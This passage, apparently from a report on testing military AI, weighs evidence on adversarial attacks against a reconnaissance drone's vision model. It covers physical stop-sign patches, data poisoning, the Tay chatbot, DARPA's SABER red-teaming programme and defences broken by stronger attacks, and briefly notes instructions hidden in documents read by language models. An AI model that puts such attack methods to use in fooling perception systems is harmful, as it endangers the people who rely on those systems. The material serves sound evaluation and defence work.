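A pattern that fools a model on a computer may not work outdoors. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known early test of this. The researchers altered stop signs so that a classifier would read them as speed-limit signs. Their algorithm searched for a single pattern that would work across many pictures of a sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. It confined the changes to the sign's surface and favoured colours that a printer could reproduce. For some versions, the researchers shaped the changes to look like graffiti, which drivers tend to ignore.

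They photographed the signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. They also filmed from a car that approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, and tested every tenth frame. The results show how often the classifier reported the particular speed limit the researchers wanted:

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier's training data | Stationary photographs | Frames from the moving car |
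|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Abstract stickers | German signs, with US stop signs added | 80% | 87.5% |

The classifier trained on US signs read every unaltered sign correctly, so the alterations caused its errors. But the researchers had built both classifiers and had full access to them. They also cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped more randomly, the US classifier still misread the sign with abstract stickers about 90 per cent of the time, but it read the sign as the intended speed limit about 70 per cent of the time.

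A fielded system has to find the sign before it can read it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two widely used object detectors, YOLO and Faster RCNN, on the same pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that close cropping had removed most of the effect of distance and angle. They also thought that a detector's imprecise boxes would disrupt a pattern by repeatedly changing its position within the box. They saw no evidence that a physical pattern could fool a detector, though they didn't rule it out.

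In October 2017, a tester could have cited their paper as a reason to leave patterned signs out of a test. By December, that exclusion would have been out of date, because Eykholt and colleagues had extended their own method to attack YOLO.

A commander can't use these success rates to predict how well a tarpaulin would work against a drone. A car approaches a sign along a road, so the attacker knows roughly where the camera will be, but a drone can arrive from any direction and at many heights. The opponent would need a pattern that works from all of them, or would have to accept one that works only some of the time.

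### What attackers have done

Supporters also point out that real attackers seem to prefer simpler methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers use simple tactics against systems that use machine learning, and that security staff have therefore given adversarial defences a low priority. In slides on the work, they report that they searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

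They then examined a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent web pages. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, so experts had to check them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

This sample included only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed any page designed well enough to make the detector confidently wrong. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

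Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the number of queries may be a poor measure of how much work an attack takes. Only three of the 88 research papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed gave any cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. A threat model for the drone should therefore estimate how many days a skilled person would need to design a tarpaulin, as well as the cost of computing and printing.

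Fielded systems can make repeated attempts harder. The first layers of Facebook's spam detection, another of their cases, block attacks that need many queries. Results are also delayed, which makes it harder for a spammer to learn from a failed attempt. An opponent on the battlefield may get even less feedback, and might have to judge whether a tarpaulin works by whether artillery fire arrives.

Other research from the period suggests that sophisticated attacks were uncommon. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary ones. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is usually part of a longer pipeline.

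This evidence is stronger for commercial systems than for military ones. Spammers can move on to an easier target, but an army has to hide from whichever drone is overhead, and it can afford to pay specialists for months. Most of the evidence also dates from 2022 or earlier.

The evidence also doesn't justify testing fewer attacks overall. A decades-old trick is still an adversarial attack if somebody uses it to fool a model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* describes the most practical attacks on network intrusion detectors as simple "blind" changes, which require no knowledge of the model and no queries. The equivalent for the drone might be mud, a net or a load of hay. A programme that tested only credible attacks would have to add these while dropping more sophisticated ones.

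Corrupting data can take just as little skill. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, to write racist tweets. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* describes this as poisoning by ordinary people trying to confuse the system. In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco and Bresnick (2026) see data corruption as a possible military strategy now that armed forces use AI to analyse large amounts of data. The US military has used one such system, Maven, for targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran. An opponent can leave false evidence for such a system to collect without having access to the model.

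### Rare attacks and expensive defences

There is also an economic argument for this position. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris argue that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for a model hardened against attack. Hardening lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and can require 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing for training. A programme that wouldn't harden its model or change anything else in response to a test has little reason to run it.

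Their cost model compares a normal model with a hardened one. Let *A* be the normal model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost through hardening. They assume that every attack fools the normal model and that the hardened model does as well on attacks as on anything else, which favours hardening. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the hardened model is better only when

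*z* < *A* × *p*.

When a drone finds 93 per cent of uncovered trucks and 1 per cent of trucks are covered, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.93 percentage points, so few programmes would do it.

But errors in war don't all cost the same, because an opponent will cover the trucks that matter most. If missing a covered truck is *k* times as costly as missing an uncovered one, the same model gives a limit of

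*z* < *A* × *kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*).

With *k* at 10 and 1 per cent of trucks covered, the drone can lose up to about 8.5 points. With 30 per cent covered, the drone can lose almost 28 points even when all errors are equally serious. Raff and colleagues, who were writing mainly for companies, accept that severe consequences or frequent attacks can justify hardening. Their argument holds for a model that sorts a firm's internal documents, but not for a drone whose targets are trying to hide from it.

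### SABER

Most of the evidence so far comes from laboratories, roads and office networks. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model, so their findings may not carry over to military operations. Bastian's slides for prospective bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), go further, stating that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings".

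Supporters of this position could quote that line. But Bastian, who manages SABER, also wrote that nobody was red-teaming AI in operational conditions. If nobody has run the tests, the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that the attacks would fail.

SABER is supposed to run attacks an adversary could carry out, in two exercises, one against a self-driving off-road vehicle and one against a small drone with rotors. *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025) describes the targets as systems that could be deployed within one to three years. The red team can use physical objects, attacks on the model, cyberattacks and electronic warfare, as long as they affect the AI. It tries to slow the vehicle down and to make the drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling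 the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model", when an opponent could also attack the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

DARPA told bidders that it would vary how much the red team knows, using white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. This could help settle the argument over Finding 5-1, because it would measure the effect of access rather than assume it. If the attacks do almost as much damage when the red team can't see the model, secrecy offers little protection.

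SABER also takes into account how hard an attack is to produce. Its score for the red team is

*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*),

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a normalised scale, and the weights *θ* add up to one. A higher *R* means a more damaging, faster or cheaper attack. After a baseline experiment, DARPA wants *R* to rise by 10, 20 and then 40 per cent over the rest of each nine-month exercise.

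Suppose the vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour normally and 10 under attack, so *P* is 0.5. If *T* is 0.4, *C* is 0.3 and the weights are equal, *R* is 2.5. If the red team then halves the time and cost of the same attack, *R* rises by 41 per cent to about 3.5. The team has met the final goal without slowing the vehicle any further. This result makes sense for judging which attacks are credible, since an opponent is more likely to use an attack that has become quicker and cheaper.

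The slides call 1/*R* a proxy for security risk, but 1/*R* falls as the attacks improve, so a low value would mean a high risk. For the drone, they also list the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. That would make *P* rise as the attack improved, so the formula works only if testers compare success rates instead.

Outsiders may have to wait for SABER's results and may never see them. The software company Kitware (2026) announced in May a two-year SABER contract that includes field tests, so the work could continue into 2028. Participants in the exercises need Secret clearances, and DARPA must approve anything they publish. The programme also excludes language models and other generative AI, so it won't show whether hidden instructions in a captured document could mislead a military AI assistant.

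### Which attacks testers can leave out

For the drone, and for a language model that reads its reports, the decision depends on how an opponent would design the attack and deliver it:

| Attack | What the opponent needs | Can testers leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing pixels in the video feed | Control of the camera, link or processor | Usually, if cyber testers have tried to get in and failed |
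| Sending the model thousands of trial pictures | A way to submit pictures and see the answers | Yes, until the opponent recovers a working drone |
| A pattern designed on the drone's own model | A stolen copy or a recovered drone | Only if the drone never flies where an opponent could recover it |
| A pattern designed on a public model | A printer and some machine-learning skill | No |
| Mud, nets and other crude covers | Almost nothing | No |
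| False or mislabelled training pictures | A source that the developers use | Only if the developers control and check every source |
| Instructions hidden in documents | A place to leave a document that the language model will read | No |

Most of the attacks that testers can safely leave out require a break-in. Cyber testers still have to check that the break-in is difficult, so this approach depends on security assessment. It saves money mainly by avoiding flights to measure the effect of attacks that an opponent couldn't deliver.

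A programme manager who wants the drone to pass has an incentive to call an attack unrealistic if the drone might fail against it. The missing decoys in US missile-defence tests are a warning of this risk. Someone outside the programme, such as an intelligence analyst, should therefore have to agree before any attack is excluded.

Testers also don't have to try every attack in flight. Flights are expensive, but testing the bare model on a computer is cheap, so an attack that is too unlikely to justify a flight may still be worth an afternoon of computer testing. If the model withstands strong attacks from people with full access to it, programme staff have less reason to worry about whether an opponent has a copy.

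### How long an exclusion lasts

When the committee published Finding 5-1 in 2023, it could reasonably assume that breaking into a protected military system took a skilled team. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have beaten the hardest cyber range, or practice network, that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. This doesn't prove that the models could break into a drone programme, but it does mean that an opponent may need far fewer experts to try, and may be able to attack many more contractors' servers at once.

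AI could also make attacks easier to design. Bastian wants SABER to lead to an autonomous tool that takes information about a system and recommends which counter-AI techniques to use on it. An opponent could build something similar. Cheaper computing alone may matter less. In tests on a working malware detector, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* found that searching through more candidate changes at each step brought only limited gains, because the gradients already identified the changes that mattered. Attackers are more likely to lack expertise, which AI models are starting to supply.

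Testers who exclude an attack should therefore record the reason and set an expiry date. If they excluded it because the network was secure, they should repeat the cyber tests with the best AI tools an opponent could get, probably every few months. If they excluded it because the opponent had no copy of the model, the exclusion ends when a drone is lost, since the opponent could recover the model from the wreck. That is late to start designing adversarial patterns, and testers who had already tried some on their own model would at least know how much the opponent could do with a recovered copy.

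## Whether reliability and robustness scores predict behaviour under attack

Designing adversarial patterns requires scarce specialists, while every programme already measures how well its drone detects ordinary trucks. If models that detect ordinary trucks well also detected patterned ones well, a programme could buy the drone with the best ordinary detection rate and spend little on testing with patterned tarpaulins. It would then matter much less which office had to test for attacks.

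Errors under attack are linked to errors in random noise, so reliability and robustness scores might predict behaviour under attack. However, DoD warns developmental testers about sensitivity to small input changes, which is a reason to doubt that the scores do.

### Two averages over the same inputs

Let *x* stand for one input, such as a picture of a truck at dusk, and let *Op*(*x*) be its probability in the operational profile. Let *fail*(*x*) be 1 if the model gets the picture wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The failure probability is the average of these failures over the profile:

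failure probability = Σ *Op*(*x*) × *fail*(*x*).

Zhao and colleagues write this as an integral because pictures vary continuously, but the idea is the same. Testers estimate this number by flying over 1,000 trucks drawn from the profile and counting the misses.

Adversarial risk uses the same pictures with the same weights, but an attacker may now alter each one. Write *δ* for a change and Δ for the set of changes within the attacker's limits, such as every pattern that fits on a truck's roof. Then

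adversarial risk = Σ *Op*(*x*) × max *fail*(*x* + *δ*),

where the maximum is over all the changes in Δ. It equals 1 if at least one of them makes the model fail and 0 if none does.

If Δ includes making no change, adversarial risk can't be smaller than the failure probability, because the attacker can leave alone any picture the model already gets wrong and the failure still counts. Without that option, adversarial risk could be smaller. For example, if testers tied a brightly coloured tarpaulin to every truck, the trucks might be easier to find and the miss rate could fall below the ordinary one, whereas a real opponent would take the tarpaulins off.

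A low failure probability, however, puts no useful limit on adversarial risk, which can still be 100 per cent. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 image classifiers. One of them, trained in the ordinary way on a set of small pictures called CIFAR-10, got 94.85 per cent of the test pictures right, but none after a search algorithm slightly altered the pixels. This can happen if each picture has just one group of slightly altered versions that the model misclassifies, and the group can be so small that random sampling almost never finds it.

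Testers can rarely calculate the maximum exactly, so they report the worst failure their search found, which may understate the risk.

### A detector that misses 2 per cent

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose engineers give the drone a better detector, which misses 20 of 1,000 ordinary vehicles. The estimated failure probability is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3.1 per cent. Testers then try one tarpaulin pattern, and the detector misses 60 per cent of the vehicles that carry it. If the opponent puts the pattern on a share *a* of the vehicles, the overall miss rate is

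0.02 × (1 − *a*) + 0.60 × *a*.

That is 7.8 per cent if a tenth of the vehicles carry the pattern and 31 per cent if half do, and the opponent chooses that share, *a*.

The confidence interval accounts for the chance involved in sampling 1,000 vehicles, but it applies to later vehicles only if they come from the same profile. An opponent who covers one vehicle in fifty raises the true miss rate to about 3.2 per cent, which is above the top of the interval. Sampling 100,000 ordinary vehicles would shrink the interval to roughly 1.9 to 2.1 per cent, but the drone would still miss 31 per cent of vehicles if the opponent covered half of them.

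The 60 per cent figure is also only a minimum estimate of the adversarial risk, because it comes from a single pattern. A better designer might reach 90 per cent.

Checking a vehicle more than once may help much less against the pattern than against ordinary misses, because the same pattern is on the roof each time and the same model processes it. If each check has an independent 2 per cent chance of missing an ordinary vehicle, three checks will all miss it with probability 0.02³, or eight times in a million. If the pattern's successes were independent too, three checks would reduce its success rate from 60 per cent to about 22 per cent. But if the pattern works every time on some vehicles and never on the rest, three checks will still miss 60 per cent of the patterned vehicles, which is 75,000 times the rate for ordinary vehicles.

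Ordinary misses aren't fully independent either. A truck that is half under a tree on one pass will probably still be there on the next, so eight in a million is too optimistic even without an opponent. Testers can measure this dependence by flying several passes over ordinary vehicles, but those flights won't measure how much the looks depend on each other when a pattern is present. A look from another height or through the thermal camera should help more than repeating the same one, since a single pattern would have to work against several different views.

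### What errors in noise reveal

The best evidence that ordinary errors can predict adversarial ones is in a 2019 paper by Gilmer et al. It relates a model's error rate on images with random noise to the distance between an image and its nearest adversarial example.

We can treat a picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image file. A boundary separates the points where the model gives the right answer from those where it gives a wrong one. We assume that this boundary is flat and lies at distance *d* from the picture, and we add noise by drawing a random amount for every number in the file from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Most of this noise moves the picture parallel to the boundary, which doesn't change the model's answer. The movement straight towards the boundary also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and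 the model fails when that movement exceeds *d*.

Write *μ* for the error rate in noise and Φ(*t*) for the probability that a standard normal draw is below *t*. Then

*μ* = Φ(−*d*/*σ*), and so *d* = −*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*μ*).

With *σ* at 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and *d* is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 numbers, so the noise typically moves it a distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. The model still classifies the picture correctly after 99 out of 100 random moves of that length, but a well-aimed move about 1/24 as long causes an error.

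By the same formula, if engineers reduced the error rate in noise 10,000-fold, from one in a hundred to one in a million, *d* would rise from 0.23 to only about 0.48. The attacker would then need a change only about twice as large.

Real boundaries curve, so Gilmer et al. checked the formula on several classifiers. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused errors 1 per cent of the time, then searched for the nearest error. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction, though the prediction could be well off for individual pictures. For one CIFAR-10 picture, the formula put the nearest error at a distance of 0.081, and the search found one at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, the formula put the nearest "miniature poodle" answer at 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong answer on the same photograph found one at 0.024.

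For pictures that already contain noise, the result does not depend on a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is at most −*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*μ*), whatever the boundary's shape. A flat boundary gives this maximum distance, so it is the best case for the defender. A poor score in noise therefore proves that small adversarial changes exist, but a good score only raises the upper limit on how robust the model might be, which does not guarantee a buyer that the model is robust.

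Noise tests can still expose a bad defence. Gilmer et al. ran them on several published defences that earlier work had shown to make errors harder for attacks to find rather than remove them, and none improved accuracy in noise. A tester can run the same check in an afternoon on a model said to resist attacks, but could also wrongly reject a defence that works. For example, one model for handwritten digits had become more resistant to small changes without becoming more accurate in noise.

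There are two problems with applying these results to the drone. The distances describe slight changes spread over the whole picture, while a tarpaulin drastically changes a small part of it. Noise is also a poor substitute for weather. Training against attacks and training on noisy pictures both improved the average result across 15 simulated corruptions, but made models worse in fog and at low contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model was 85.7 per cent accurate and the attack-trained one 55.3 per cent. Hardening the drone this way might stop it working in haze.

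The way testers save pictures can change a classifier's accuracy, even when no attacker is involved. One classifier was 57 per cent accurate on very noisy pictures held in the computer's memory but 10 per cent accurate on the same kind of pictures saved as compressed files, although a person can hardly see the difference.

### From simulated changes to real ones

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones. They tested 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. The artificial conditions included noise, blur, simulated weather and small attacks. The natural conditions used only unmodified pictures, such as those in a new test set collected the same way as the original.

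Better models tend to do better on everything, which makes raw scores misleading. Suppose one model falls from 80 per cent on the original photographs to 75 on the new ones, and another falls from 90 to 76. The one that ends at 76 scores higher on both sets but has lost far more. Taori and colleagues therefore used 78 ordinary models to work out what accuracy to expect on the new pictures, given a model's accuracy on the old ones. They then defined

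effective robustness = accuracy on the new pictures − the accuracy expected from the old ones.

Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on the new ImageNet photographs had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to simulated corruptions and −0.05, or practically none, with robustness to attacks. Testers who already know a model's ordinary accuracy would learn almost nothing more about its performance on those photographs by attacking it.

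Attack-trained models were a partial exception on two sets of video frames that look nearly identical to a person. They beat expectations by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points, but they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the gain rarely made up for it. The attack-trained versions of one standard design were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version on one set and 0.7 points less accurate on the other. Steadier answers might help a drone, which sees a truck in many successive frames, but probably not enough to justify losing 8.5 points of accuracy.

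Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disagreed with part of this. They built four new real-world datasets and found that larger models and artificially altered training pictures helped with some natural changes, mainly in texture and fine image detail, but not with others, such as a change of country. No method helped consistently. Taori and colleagues examined one of the four datasets, which shows objects in forms such as sculptures and paintings, and found an attack-trained model that beat expectations by 22.7 points. The answer therefore depends heavily on the type of natural change, and a programme can't assume that a result about paintings will hold for a move from desert to forest.

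For the drone's buyers, it is more useful to compare ordinary accuracy with accuracy under attack. In Taori and colleagues' study, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs almost perfectly. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes the same straight-line relationship for several other natural changes, and notes that small pixel attacks don't follow it. Ordinarily trained models usually have little or no resistance to such attacks, however accurate they are. A good detection rate over one region is therefore some evidence that the drone will do well over a similar region, but hardly any evidence that it will detect patterned trucks.

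Newer studies haven't overturned this. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares scores under simulated corruptions with scores on ACDC, a set of real driving scenes in bad conditions, and reports a strong positive correlation. The comparison uses raw scores, so some of the correlation may come from better models doing better on both. The result still supports simulating conditions such as fog in reliability tests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes classifiers that were trained on images with mild natural variation and then coped with stronger variation. Both results concern natural changes, not changes an attacker has chosen to exploit the model's weak points.

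*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that each tenfold increase in a model's size goes with a fall of about 13 percentage points in the average attack success rate. Despite its name, that average includes random perturbations, simulated corruptions, and pictures of objects as artworks, so much of it measures changes that no attacker designed to beat the model. The result therefore doesn't show that a buyer could make the drone secure by ordering a bigger model.

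A theoretical paper, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), may help explain why the results vary so much. It analyses training data that contain a misleading association. In the drone's case, the trucks in the training pictures might nearly always be on roads, so the model learns to look for roads. Whether adversarial training helps or hurts under new conditions depends largely on how well each feature separates the classes. The same training could therefore make one detector better at finding trucks off the road and another worse.

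### Training against noise and training against attacks

If robustness to random changes and robustness to attacks were the same property, training for one should produce the other. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly. They used a measure called probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that a model's answer stays correct when the picture changes at random within a set distance. These are their results for one network design on CIFAR-10:

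| Training | Ordinary pictures correct | Still correct after small random changes | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.05% |
| Against attacks | 83.83% | 99.63% | 49.46% |
| Against the widest nearby region of errors | 86.35% | 99.68% | 46.53% |

The figures for random changes cover only the pictures a model got right before the changes, while those for attacks cover every test picture.

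The noise-trained model gets only about one picture in 2,000 right under attack, yet it would seem the best choice to a tester who had only the results for ordinary pictures and random changes. It is over ten points more accurate than the attack-trained model on ordinary pictures and only half a point behind on random changes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training against attacks generally brings probabilistic robustness "for free", but that training for probabilistic robustness does not generally bring robustness to attacks. Training against attacks also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Multiplying each model's ordinary accuracy by its score for random changes estimates the share of all pictures it gets right after such a change, ignoring the few that noise happens to correct. For small changes, this is about 93 per cent for the ordinary model and 84 per cent for the attack-trained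 one. When the changes are four times as large, it is about 45 per cent for the ordinary model and 80 per cent for the attack-trained one. Hardening the drone could therefore make it less reliable in mild conditions and more reliable in severe ones.

The National Academies committee had also found that performance often falls as resistance to attack improves, and that nobody understood this trade-off even on benchmark datasets. It wanted the Air Force to fund research on the trade-off under operational conditions, including cases where a person steps in.

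The benefit runs mostly one way because, if no change within the limits can make a model fail, no random change within them can either. Adversarial risk is therefore an upper bound on the failure probability for every random process that stays inside Δ. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) similarly describes adversarial robustness as a lower bound on robustness to some common corruptions. The guarantee does not cover changes outside Δ, though. Fog changes nearly every pixel by more than the usual limits allow, so a model with no adversarial errors inside those limits could still fail in fog.

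### Models that combine the two

The method of Zhao and colleagues, which weights the robustness of each small cell of inputs by the operational profile, is a serious attempt to get both kinds of evidence into one number. If *Opᵢ* is the share of inputs that fall in cell *i* and *λᵢ* is the error rate for a random input there, the failure probability is

*λ* = Σ *Opᵢ* × *λᵢ*.

For simplicity, suppose there are only two cells, both very large. 90 per cent of the vehicles are on open roads, where the detector misses 1 per cent, and 10 per cent are in woodland, where it misses 11 per cent. The total miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11, or 2 per cent, the same as in the earlier example. An opponent can raise it to 11 per cent by keeping to the woods, without using a tarpaulin. If the opponent can do nothing else, the miss rate cannot exceed that of the worst cell. Testers can report this ceiling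 without further tests, but readers cannot work it out from the weighted total alone.

The real cells have to be much smaller, so that everything in a cell has the same correct label. Local robustness then makes a large difference to the estimate, and a reliability tester who looks only at the test error can get a figure that is too high or too low. On a toy problem with points in a square, the model's test error was 1.8 per cent but the weighted estimate was 0.5 per cent, because the model was right almost everywhere around most points. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 8.5 per cent and the weighted estimate was 23.4 per cent, because the model often failed close to pictures it had got right.

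Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their basic method assumes that the available data represent the operational profile and that inputs within a cell are equally likely. Neither assumption holds under attack, because an attacker would change the profile and pick the worst input in the cell. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, they compressed the pictures to 16 dimensions and checked only the 23,000 most heavily weighted cells, so an attacker could use any of the others.

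One could adapt the method by setting *λᵢ* to 1 whenever a cell contains any error. The total would then be a form of adversarial risk in which the attacker can change an input only within its cell. It would still depend on a profile that the opponent partly controls.

Other researchers deliberately leave the attacker out. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, assume that real-world inputs come from "non-adversarial probability distributions". They consider worst-case definitions of robustness too strong for practical networks to satisfy, so they require only that a network be robust with at least a chosen probability. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, connects adversarial robustness with security, and probabilistic robustness with safety and reliability, where it is enough to keep the risk below a threshold. This division is reasonable,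 but anyone who cites a probabilistic score as proof that a system can resist attack is using it for a purpose its inventors excluded. Zhao also considers it an open problem how to get from a model's score to a claim about a whole system, because backups and human oversight change the result.

Almost identical formulas can measure different things. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026), which covers models that write software, takes a standard formula for adversarial robustness and replaces the adversarial examples with inputs from an ordinary scenario, so the formula no longer involves an attacker.

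Very rare failures are also hard to measure because estimating their probability takes so many samples. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives a rule that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ to within 10 per cent takes about 10ʳ⁺² samples. Confirming the figure of eight in a million from the three looks would take about 12.5 million sets of looks, which is more than any programme will fly.

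Multilevel splitting avoids most of that work by breaking a rare event into a series of less rare ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the general method. For the detector, testers would add random noise to pictures of trucks and keep the tenth on which the model is least confident. They would make further random changes to those pictures, again keep the worst tenth, and continue until the model no longer reports a truck. If that takes six rounds, the estimated probability of a miss is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This estimate requires far fewer trials than the 100 million that plain sampling would need. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) adapted the technique to neural networks.

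The result holds only for the noise distribution the testers choose, which in effect assumes an attacker who makes changes at random. The procedure moves towards errors much as an attacker would, but it then multiplies by the probability of reaching them at random, which doesn't matter to a real attacker. If the boundary is roughly flat, even an error rate of one in a million leaves an adversarial example at a distance of about 0.48, as calculated above.

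*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) supports the deliberate search for failures that Haugh and colleagues recommended. It argues that standard evaluations of agents trained by trial and reward are very inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures, and so can create a false sense of safety. However, the share of failures in such a search is not the failure rate in normal use.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to sampling attackers themselves. It tries to predict from a small test whether a language model will give harmful answers after release, when it might receive billions of queries. For each test query, it estimates the probability that the model will produce the harmful answer, even if the model has refused so far. Small probabilities add up over many queries. If 10,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing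 a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Much of the risk comes from the few most effective queries, so Jones and colleagues fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That could be accurate enough to decide whether a model needs more work, though a tenfold error could mean forecasting a risk of 1 per cent when the true value is 10 per cent.

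Jones and colleagues assume that the later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the attackers don't adapt. For the drone, a similar method might use 900 tarpaulins from one design program to forecast how well the best of 90,000 from the same program would work. This would be a sensible way to estimate what an opponent could achieve with that program and more computing time, but an opponent with a better program could exceed the forecast with the first tarpaulin.

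## What the result of an adversarial test shows

Suppose a red team tries 500 times to hide a truck from the drone, each time with a new pattern from the same design program, and the drone finds the truck every time. If each pattern works with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 500 fail is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.6 per cent. The team can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the program's patterns work less than about 0.6 per cent of the time.

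This bound applies only to the program the team used. The results do not rule out a better program whose patterns work every time. Another 4,500 failures would lower the bound to 0.06 per cent, but only for the same program. If the team had flown one pattern 500 times, the bound would apply to that pattern alone.

Even 0.6 per cent may be too high. An opponent with a copy of the model can try patterns on a computer before printing any. If each pattern had a 0.6 per cent chance of working, 100 tries would produce at least one success about 45 per cent of the time.

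A successful attack is much stronger evidence. The drone misses 7 per cent of ordinary trucks, so one missed truck could be bad luck. But if a pattern hides three trucks in three separate places, chance is a poor explanation, because the drone would miss three ordinary trucks in a row only about once in 3,000 tries.

### Defences that only appeared to work

Researchers have often concluded that a defence was strong when the attack used to test it was weak. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had claimed that these defences withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven of them disrupted the gradients that attackers use to search for errors, so the usual search failed even though the errors were still there. Athalye and colleagues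 built attacks for each of the seven, keeping to the limits its designers had set, and broke six completely and one partly.

One defence randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. The classifier was 32.8 per cent accurate under the strongest attack its designers tried, and they dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero.

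Another defence encoded pixel values in a new way and also trained the model against attacks. Its designers measured 80 per cent accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30 per cent. A model trained against attacks without the new encoding kept 47 per cent accuracy, so anyone who chose by the published figures would have picked the worse model. The two defences that held up both relied on training against attacks.

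Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a good result comes from a faulty attack. One is that the attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of its changes. Others are that looser limits don't raise the success rate, that an attacker with full access does worse than one without it, and that random guessing finds errors a directed search missed. For the drone, testers could let the design program repaint the whole picture on a computer. If the program still can't hide the truck, it is broken, and its 500 failures are nearly worthless as evidence.

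Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the signs don't always appear, so a weak defence can pass the checklist.

### Problems with the attack software

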